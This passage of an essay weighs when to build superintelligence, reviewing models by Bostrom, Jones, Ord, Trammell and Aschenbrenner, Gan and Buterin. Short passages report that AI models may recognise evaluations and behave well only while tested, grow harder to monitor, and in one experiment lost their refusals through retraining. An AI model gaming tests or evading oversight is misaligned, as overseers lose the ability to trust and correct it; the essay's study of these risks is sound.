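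Bostrom also considers what happens if the world changes while the finished system waits. Near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous, and doubling the death rate modestly shortens the best pause. Better medicine lengthens it. If doctors could slow ageing by 90% without superintelligence, a 50-year wait would lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years does now. In the basic formula, if *m*₀ fell to *m*₁, the target risk would be zero, and people should not launch while any danger remained. In Bostrom's fuller models, it would still be best to launch eventually, because those models include discounting and a better quality of life. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on superintelligence being the only way for people now alive to live much longer. Bostrom thinks big cuts in mortality are unlikely to come quickly without it, but he doesn't estimate how likely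 they are over the next 20 or 40 years, when they would matter most to his answer.

### Testing before launch

So far the planner has known the new system's risk exactly. In Bostrom's last model, the planner starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

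By the first test, the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best policy then depends on the test results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and continues working on it if it keeps failing. The expected delay is short under most starting assumptions.

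The weak point is the assumption that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. A system that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends would pass however dangerous it was, so the planner would learn nothing about its safety from a pass. This is already a practical worry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety case that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

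### When the prize is money

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He asks how long people should run it. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at the start.

The answer depends on how much people value their lives compared with what they consume. A year of life is worth about $250,000 by American estimates, and average annual consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The expected loss of life from running the AI for another year is then equivalent to 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so it should run. But as people get richer, money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth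 ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly money loses its value to them. Under log utility, every doubling of income increases wellbeing by the same amount. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* years of consumption. That value reaches ten only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years of 10% growth. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

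Economists more often assume that extra money loses its value faster as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 2, another standard assumption, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and never reaches 7, no matter how rich people become. A year of life is then worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, which reaches ten when people are only 57% richer. People should therefore run the AI for four and a half years and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

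Under log utility, the optimal choice is to run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but never to switch it on if the risk is 2%. At 2%, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while growth adds only 10%. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so his results can't be used to decide whether to stop. But they show that the optimal policy can change completely within the range where people ordinarily disagree about AI risk.

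Jones's simple model also assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off, which makes switching it off look worse than it is. If the economy instead keeps growing at an ordinary 2% a year, the best length of time to run the AI under near-log utility falls from 37 years to 15.

The upper limit on wellbeing explains why even a singularity doesn't persuade Jones's cautious planner. Infinite wealth would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, which could justify a risk of at most one in seven. With 2% growth, people would eventually get much of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to about 7%. Under log utility, infinite wealth is infinitely good, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking. Jones finds this unappealing, which is a reason to distrust log utility at such high levels of wealth.

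Poorer people should be willing to accept more risk, since an increase in income helps them more. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only up to about 0.8%. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about the poor in a different way. Any risk the world takes would therefore be too high for some people and too low for others.

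### Why longer lives change the answer

The extinction risk Jones finds acceptable is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. In a second model, he treats extinction as a single risk at the start and assumes AI cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With a risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Most of the increase comes from the extra years. At the discount rate Jones uses, halving mortality makes a life worth a third more, which alone would justify a 25% risk.

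The reason is that, in his model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first did, but a second century of healthy life might be as good as the first. He also counts a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, because each individual has the same chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and says this could lower the acceptable risk.

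So Bostrom and Jones mostly agree about method. Bostrom finds high risks acceptable because he multiplies remaining life by 35 and assumes the later years keep most of their value, apart from discounting. Someone who thinks a person can get only so much out of life, however long it lasts, should apply Jones's reasoning about money to years too, and would accept much less risk. The disagreement is about whether living for 1,400 years would be many times better than living for 80.

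### Paying for safety

People can also spend money to lower the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

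However much people would pay to avoid the risk, spending is justified only if it reduces that risk. Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or roughly $4.5 trillion a year for the United States. This lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

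Jones also ran ten million simulations in which he varied the size of the risk, the value of a life, the time available and how effectively spending reduces the risk. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. All these figures leave out future generations, and even modest concern for them would raise the budget considerably.

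It is hard to imagine safety researchers making good use of trillions of dollars a year. But society can also spend by giving up economic activity, which made up most of that 4% during Covid. Delaying a profitable AI system to make it safer has the same kind of cost. On Jones's numbers, a delay that costs several per cent of GDP could be a bargain if it reduces the risk.

### What the models leave out

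Bostrom's paper upset several people who had learned about AI risk from him. One of them, the mathematician Olle Häggström, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that it leaves out most of what people care about. He points out that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work made him famous for taking future generations seriously. Häggström also thinks that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Launching anyway, on the grounds that they don't understand their own interests, would in his view be a very dangerous kind of paternalism. He adds that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

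Bostrom has replied to similar complaints that he treats the person-affecting view as one part of a reasonable morality, not the whole truth, and thinks it worth working out what each part implies. He also argues that governments already act much more as if they cared about their living citizens than about everyone who might ever exist. That is a fair account of how governments behave, but a government can ignore distant generations in its budget and still care whether there are any.

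Häggström's guess about public opinion is plausible, though some of the people who refuse would probably do so because they don't believe anyone could live to 1,000. They might answer differently if a doctor showed them a treatment. But parents who refuse because they want their children to outlive them, or because they want the world to go on, aren't making a mistake that better medicine would correct.

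Someone who shares Bostrom's assumptions but also cares even a little about humanity's future should prefer a much longer wait than his answer implies. In the example with a 50% starting risk, suppose that people would give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of later generations. They could then wait about 20 years instead of nine and a half, and the risk at launch would be about 7% instead of 19%. The extra decade takes away so few expected years because expected life changes slowly around the best date.

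One reader raised a different objection in the online discussion of the paper. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch kills. If so, the now-or-never rule would also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, more than the 40 that people now have left. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous. The reader added that a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse than this massacre for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the surviving 3% could have children, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody.

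Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when launching is acceptable, and that his later models are less crude. He also said that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting a technology develop is not, even if the numbers are the same. The massacre would also leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives.

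This is partly right. Societies build roads knowing that some people will die on them, and nobody thinks this would justify executing the same number of drivers. But road users mostly choose to travel, and they get something in return for the risk. The reader's objection succeeds against anyone who takes expected years of life as the only test. It also applies to the later models, whose recommendations include launches with a substantial chance of killing everyone. The explanation for why the gamble is permissible when the massacre isn't has to come from outside the model, and the most natural candidate is that people agreed to the gamble.

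Both Bostrom and Jones also treat death as the worst outcome. If a failed launch instead left people in permanent servitude, living just as long as they would after a successful launch but with lives as bad as those would have been good, Bostrom's now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to about 49%. On the other hand, a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which Bostrom points out would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. Neither model includes an estimate of how likely these possibilities are.

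### How fast is AI getting safer?

Every waiting time above depends on *r*, the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. With a starting risk of 50%, under the basic formula, it is best to launch at once if *r* is below about 2.4% a year, and to wait nearly ten years if *r* is 8%. Nobody has measured *r* well enough to choose between those answers.

There is no agreed way to measure the risk that a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but a better score may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on the test. Rapidly improving scores could therefore reflect a high *r* or no progress at all.

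The companies' own risk ratings don't show steady improvement either. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, one step worse. The two reports don't cover quite the same ground, and Anthropic thought the evidence might still support a rating of very low. More importantly, the ratings describe the models that existed at the time, whereas *P* in Bostrom's formula is the risk from launching a superintelligence. More capable models could raise the risk ratings even while safety research was going well.

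The reasons behind a rating are therefore more useful than the rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. But if they are right, most of today's safety will disappear as the models improve, and we can infer very little from it about how safe a superintelligence would be.

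That protection may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November with much better access to company data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Automated researchers could also do safety work, and might raise *r* a great deal, as Bostrom expects. But they would also speed up the arrival of systems that need much better safety work than today's.

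Two reports from December 2026 give reasons to doubt current safety methods. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which is one of the main things human overseers check. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace that check yet. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape a model's character often change its behavior only in narrow situations. Safety work needs to succeed beyond those situations, because a superintelligence would meet many that nobody had trained it for.

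None of this gives a number for *r*, but it makes a high one hard to believe for current methods. In Bostrom's formula, a low *r* can be a reason to hurry, because waiting achieves little when safety research is slow. This follows only if *r* is fixed. In Jones's 2025 paper, spending can reduce the risk, and governments and companies could put far more money, people and computing power into safety research than they do now. In the example with a 50% starting risk, raising *r* from 2% to 10% would add about 200 years to the expected life of everyone alive today.

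## Does faster progress help in the long run?

Bostrom's 2026 paper and Jones's models leave out future generations. The impersonal view includes them, so on that view humanity has far more to lose from extinction, but also more to lose from delay. Some economists argue that delay can make extinction more likely.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost to delay. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could get 10^42 computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second. That is enough to run 10^38 minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, he also considered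 ten billion biological humans around each star, which gives a loss of more than 10^13 lives per second.

On these numbers, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. But delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A utilitarian who started out wanting speed should therefore follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

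The number of lives per star doesn't affect this comparison, because ten times as many people would make both a year's delay and a percentage point of risk ten times as bad. Only the length of the future matters, and it needn't be astronomically long for a percentage point of risk to outweigh a year's delay. Even if humanity had just 10,000 years left, a percentage point of risk would be as bad as a century's delay.

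Bostrom made an exception for the person-affecting view, on which speed matters too. On other views, safety takes priority over speed whenever the two conflict, though the argument doesn't show that they do.

### Skipping a year

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines that everything, including science, wealth, institutions and morals, moves a year ahead of schedule. In a simple example, quality of life rises by one point a year, from 1 to 10, and then humanity ends, for a total of 55. A year's head start means people skip the year at 1 and begin at 2. If humanity still ends on the original date, they gain a year at 11 and the total is 65. If the end also comes a year sooner, they stop at 10 and the total is 54. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where you reach the best songs sooner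 but hear one fewer song overall.

Faster progress doesn't change when humanity ends if the sun burns out, or if an asteroid or supervolcano kills everyone, because the timing of these events doesn't depend on how advanced humanity is. It brings the end forward if people destroy themselves in a nuclear war, use up their resources, or succumb to accumulated bureaucracy and decadence. Extinction by misaligned superintelligence would also come sooner if people built the superintelligence sooner.

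Ord argues that the usual case for progress leaves out humanity's eventual end. Many economic models let growth run forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward, which reminds him of a Ponzi scheme. Others discount the future so heavily that the last generations hardly count. Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad, or that one kind of ending is more likely than the other. He also doesn't claim that stagnation would be better, since he compares progress now with the same progress a year later.

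An advocate of progress can reply that the bet is still a good one. In the example, a year's head start gains 10 points if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if it isn't, so it pays on average if the chance of a fixed date is better than one in eleven. If the last year would be a hundred times as good as this one, a 1% chance is enough. (Someone who thinks factory farming makes the present worse than nothing would be glad to skip a year in either case.)

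*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post, makes a similar argument. Civilisations that destroy themselves probably do so early, before they have spread into space or become wise, so most value lies in futures with a fixed end, and people should act as if they were in one. The post adds that this argument fails if self-destruction is likely enough. For example, if self-destruction were 15 times as likely as a fixed end, it would outweigh fixed-end futures with ten times the value. But the post should compare how much difference one year makes in each future, rather than each future's total value, and that difference depends only on how good the first and last years are.

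### How much a head start is worth

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* compares a head start with other lasting changes. Let *N* be the value of a year now, *F* the value of the final year, *A* the value of an average year and *T* the number of years left.

| Change | Value added if the end date is fixed | Value added if the end date moves |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement: everything happens a year earlier | *F* − *N* | −*N* |
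| Speed-up: progress is 1% faster forever | about 1% × (*F* − *A*) × *T* | about −1% × *A* × *T* |
| Gain: every year is better by a fixed amount *g* | *g* × *T* | no shift in the end date |
| Enhancement: every year is 1% better | 1% × *A* × *T* | no shift in the end date |
| Humanity is 1% more likely to survive the near future | 1% × *A* × *T* | no shift in the end date |

An advancement is the only change whose value doesn't grow with the length of the future. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical species, a one-year advancement is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of surviving the near future. This assumes that humanity's final years are about as good as its average ones, and that both are much better than today.

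A permanent speed-up could be worth far more, but only if it wouldn't have happened anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started first probably only made it happen sooner. The same is likely true of AI while several companies are within months of each other.

So we can almost ignore the value of the head start. If building AI a year sooner raises or lowers the chance of extinction by much more than one in a million, that effect will decide whether hurrying was right.

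### Rich enough to be careful

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster progress usually lowers the chance of extinction. It first considers dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as nuclear arsenals. A society that develops twice as fast spends half as long at each level of technology, and so faces half the risk there. A society that stops developing would, as Aschenbrenner put it in Works in Progress' *Securing posterity*, "simply stagnate at this high level of risk". At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

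Moving faster helps only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. The economists see hope in the idea that "safety is a luxury", meaning that richer people are willing to sacrifice more for it, as in Jones's models. Danger therefore rises with technology at first and later falls. The economists call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed a similar path.

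In their model, *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of sacrificing it for safety. Actual consumption is *Ax*, and the yearly hazard is

hazard = *d* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *d* is a constant. Survival in the long run requires two things. First, β must be larger than α, which means that people can reduce the danger without getting poorer if they put all their growth into safety. Second, extra consumption must lose its value faster than it does under log utility. If it doesn't, people go on buying too much consumption, and the hazard never falls quickly enough to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

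Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with an annual hazard that is 0.1% today, rises for about another 25 years and then falls. In this example, humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. If all technology jumped ahead by ten years, the chance would rise to about 65.7%, because people would skip a decade of risk. By Bostrom's 2003 reckoning, a gain of 0.7 percentage points would justify millions of years of delay, but it is small compared with the risks that many researchers see in AI. A one-off extinction risk of just over 1% from the jump would cancel the benefit.

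### Does AI fit the model?

The 2024 result requires all technology to advance together, including the technology that keeps people safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protection improves over time at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. The hazard after *t* years is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If *A* grows in proportion to 1 + *t*, or faster, catastrophe is certain. AI could resemble this case if laws, treaties and public understanding develop at their usual pace while AI capabilities keep doubling.

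Society must also respond sensibly to danger as it gets richer. One reader objected, in an online discussion of an early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that fear of conquest can make countries build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the AI-specific problem that the extra spending on safety may never come if developers fix a powerful system's values before people realise how dangerous growth has become.

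Wealth may also arrive too late. Ten years of growth at 2% makes people only 22% richer, and many forecasters expect superhuman AI within that time. If AI makes people much richer, it will do so during or after the dangerous period. Nor is lack of money the main obstacle now. By Jones's estimates, Americans should already be spending several per cent of GDP on reducing AI risk. Ord put spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million in 2020. Several per cent of American GDP would be around ten thousand times as much, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure is a large underestimate.

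*Summary: High risk, low reward* describes a different objection from the philosopher David Thorstad. He argued that risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version comes from consumption, when the worst dangers probably come from technology. The objection no longer seems decisive, because in the 2024 version technology raises the hazard directly and the curve still appears.

Some people who want faster AI have taken up the model. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* discusses it under the heading "Why faster may be safer". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their results are not an argument against regulating risky technology. One of the main ways growth helps in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

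### Risk per year and risk per transition

Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A transition risk comes from the change itself. For example, switching on the first superintelligence could be a one-time danger, whether people do it this year or in fifty years. Speed may not affect that risk, just as six rounds of Russian roulette are equally deadly in a minute or a month. If so, people can avoid the risk only by never switching on a superintelligence.

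But hurrying may make each step more dangerous, because people have less time to notice mistakes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time each step takes and multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ − 1). The total halves if ζ = 0, which is pure state risk, stays the same if ζ = 1, and doubles if ζ = 2.

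Most real technologies probably involve both kinds of risk, so the safest speed is somewhere in between. Suppose getting through a dangerous stage of technology adds 1% of risk for every year it takes, plus 25% divided by the number of years because of haste. Taking one year then carries about a 23% chance of catastrophe. Taking five years lowers that to about 10%, but taking twenty raises it again to 19%. Adding a risk that was the same at any speed would increase the total danger without changing the best pace.

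In the revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. This is a good reason to doubt that stopping all progress would be safe. But the result is about technology as a whole and doesn't establish a safe speed for AI.

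Sensible policy can make faster progress safer, because people take more precautions when risks come faster. With the numbers from the 2024 illustration, a brief acceleration would lower total risk for any ζ below 5, instead of only below 1. But this result applies only once society has started making sacrifices for safety, which in the illustration is still about 25 years away. The result also assumes that one precaution can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own. AI safety includes both kinds of precaution. A good method for reading a model's internal workings might serve every developer, while each new model needs its own tests.

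### What people do with the time

If ζ is 1 or less, slowing down is useful only if people use the time to make later steps safer. Moving through a peak of risk twice as fast halves its state risk, however high the peak is. A high peak, which AI might bring, is therefore not enough to defeat the case for speed, though one reader suspected it was in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, another online discussion. But waiting may be safer if people can lower the peak before they reach it.

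In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this for AI. The paper considers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. A developer can pause and move its computing power from capability research to safety research. A 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk to 15%.

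These results depend on Gan's assumptions, so they aren't independent evidence that pausing works. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement that a year of safety work would lower the risk to 40%. The 15% comes from assuming that the extra computing power more than doubles the rate of learning. Gan also assumes that the danger is over once the 18 months of development are complete.

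The reasoning behind it is more useful than the percentages. Let *m* be the fraction by which a month of research lowers all later hazard, *H* the total hazard still ahead and *w* the hazard of spending that month with the current system. A short pause reduces risk when

*m* × *H* > *w*

At the start, *H* is about 1.39 (a 75% chance of catastrophe) and *w* is only 0.00235, because the first system isn't very dangerous. The pause is therefore worthwhile if research lowers later hazard by more than about 0.17% a month, which is one-fiftieth of the rate that Gan assumes for a developer's usual safety effort. Someone who takes the impersonal view and thinks the risk ahead is large needs to expect only modest progress from safety research to favour an early pause.

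Under the same formula, a pause as late as month 17 raises the total risk even if it is devoted to safety research, because the current system is already very dangerous and little of the transition remains. Slowing down throughout also raises the risk if the safety research achieves nothing. In that case, limiting capability research to stretch the 18 months to 30 adds about five percentage points.

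Pausing at the start is best only if early discoveries still apply to later systems. If they lose half their protective value along the way, and safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to pause is about nine months in. This supports Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later, but the benefit of waiting is modest here, with a 27% risk after the later pause compared with 30% after an immediate one.

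A pause can also lead to a rush afterwards, because computing power keeps growing while development stands still. In Gan's model, the rush can help. Even if safety research is useless, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly five points, because the developer then passes through the most dangerous stages faster. This assumes that transition risk rises in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, the rush could make the pause harmful. The developer could avoid the rush by resuming at its original pace. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so the original pace would then take an eighth of the developer's computers instead of half, leaving more for safety research.

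## Can dangerous technologies be made to come later than protective ones?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth makes people safer only if protective technology keeps up with everything else. People can try to ensure this by speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. Bostrom calls this differential technological development and argued for it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It differs from the general progress Ord considered, in which everything advances together.

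### Closing the gap

Suppose that in ten years many people will be able to engineer a pandemic virus, and that in fifteen years good defences will make such a virus nearly harmless. If the chance of catastrophe in between is 2% a year, the five-year gap carries a risk of about 10%. Bringing the defences forward by three years cuts the risk to about 4%, and also delaying the ability to engineer the virus by two years closes the gap. Delaying both technologies by fifty years would leave the gap at five years.

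The idea is much older than its name. In China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make conquest impractical. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg also imagines vaccines arriving before long sea voyages. Nothing forced them to come later, and having them first could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

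Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's principle into a scheme for funders and regulators. They separate technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it. Applied to engineered viruses, the scheme looks like this:

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Makes harm more likely or worse | Experiments that make viruses spread more easily |
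| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Weak points that researchers build into modified viruses |
| Defensive | Limits the harm without changing the risky technology | Vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses |
| Substitute | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Vaccines for wild animals that don't rely on a contagious virus |

A funder using the scheme would pay for the broad vaccine before the experiments, because the vaccine could protect people against strains that don't exist yet. The funder might also pay for better screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA can check orders against a list of known pathogens, but a newly designed virus wouldn't be on the list.

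All this assumes that money can change when a technology arrives. Solar power is the best evidence that it can. Governments and companies kept paying for solar research and panels while the panels were still too expensive to compete, and the price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings make a panel almost 90% cheaper. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technology forward by at least a decade, but few protective technologies will ever get a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

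Money works best when the new technology acts directly on the problem, people can agree on whether it works, and it improves something that already exists. An air filter meets all three conditions.

### Defensive accelerationism

In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin published an essay agreeing with much of it. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared digital record that no single organisation controls). He accepted that people lose a great deal when technology is delayed, but thought its direction mattered as well as its speed. He argued that the ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to protect it, and that the pursuit of profit alone would not have achieved this. He called his alternative d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

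Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), gives technologies a two-part test. A technology should be naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying. It should also keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Cameras on every citizen might stop terrorists but would fail the test because they give so much power to whoever is watching. Buterin thinks the two parts support each other because people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector, and he gives Switzerland as an example.

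He wants faster progress on physical protection, biology, computer security and the quality of public information. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which filtered air slows the virus, pocket testers detect it in a room, and 60% of people take simple precautions, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months. For public information, he likes prediction markets and Community Notes, a feature on X that attaches a correction to a post when people who usually disagree with each other find the correction helpful.

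Superintelligence fits this programme badly. In 2023, Buterin hoped people would build AI as a set of tools and gradually connect it to their own brains, so that the eventual superintelligence would be partly human. Critics replied that AGI might be three years away, too soon for most of these defences. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay. He conceded that if AI risk is high and time is short, people may also have to slow dangerous technology down.

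He prefers legal liability, and would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to do catastrophic harm. This would give companies a strong reason to secure their computers and laboratories. If liability wasn't enough, he would support a temporary cut in the world's AI computing power. He considers both measures stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. His concession matters more now because forecasters expect superhuman AI sooner than they did when he made it.

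### The safety that nobody buys

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen looks for grounds for hope, though he doubts that superintelligence would reduce other dangers. He fears that science will one day produce "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. He thinks it foolish to deny this danger, but he doesn't want to give up on science. He proposes "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with capability.

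Markets provide some of that safety on their own. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, suffered several crashes soon after its launch, and its sales never recovered. Rival manufacturers studied the crashes and built safer aircraft. Customers could see the danger and refuse to fly. But when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread across everyone, as with carbon emissions, customers have little reason to pay for safety.

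AI companies try hard to make their models obedient because customers want that. Nielsen argues that this kind of alignment work can increase the danger, because it makes AI more attractive to buyers, whose money then pays for more powerful systems. He also argues that once some people can build an aligned superintelligence, others will be able to build an unaligned one. He cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group with a model that anyone could download. The normal version usually refused to help people obtain the 1918 flu virus, but a version retrained to remove its refusals gave some participants nearly all the key information.

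Nielsen's argument is a good reason not to count all alignment research as protective, but it isn't a reason to stop the research, because a superintelligence that nobody can align would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Funders who accept his argument should support work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as finding evidence that a profitable model is unsafe.

Governments could also tax dangerous AI, which Nielsen thinks is worth exploring, but they would have to put a price on the danger. Under the last three American presidents, government estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide ranged from less than $10 to more than $200, and AI's dangers are much harder to measure.

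### Which AI abilities should come first?

People who favour this approach also apply it within AI. They want systems that can do alignment research, find security flaws, forecast events and help people deliberate to be developed before systems that can design weapons or improve themselves without supervision. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes using AI to improve human decision-making and giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers, which could help them preserve democracy.

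Cyber defence has produced some of the clearest results. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $150 a task.

Forecasting and deliberation have made progress too. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best language model it had tested, but that the gap was on course to close around the end of 2026. In a study published in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers had an AI write joint statements for groups of people who disagreed about politics, and participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. This is encouraging, but preferring a statement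 doesn't mean a group will make a better decision.

Funding for this work is growing, but it is tiny beside the trillions invested in American AI. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, reported that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay. The UK AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. AI companies also pay for such research.

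More money would help some fields more than others. Software security suits AI because a computer can check whether a repair stops an attack, which lets AI practise millions of times. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence would be safe. Without intervention, AI will therefore improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to check automatically, whether or not they offer the most protection.

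### Tools for attack and defence

Many of these abilities help attackers as much as defenders. An AI that finds software flaws is equally useful to a company repairing them and a thief trying to break in. Nielsen quotes von Neumann's warning that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together "to separate the lions from the lambs".

A purely defensive tool protects whoever owns it. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum post, argues that such tools preserve the status quo, which may be a bad one. Methods that stop users from tricking an AI into misbehaving are an important part of AI safety, but they would also help a dictator who uses AI to censor the internet, because dissidents could no longer trick it. The post adds that a country with better bunkers might be more willing to start a war.

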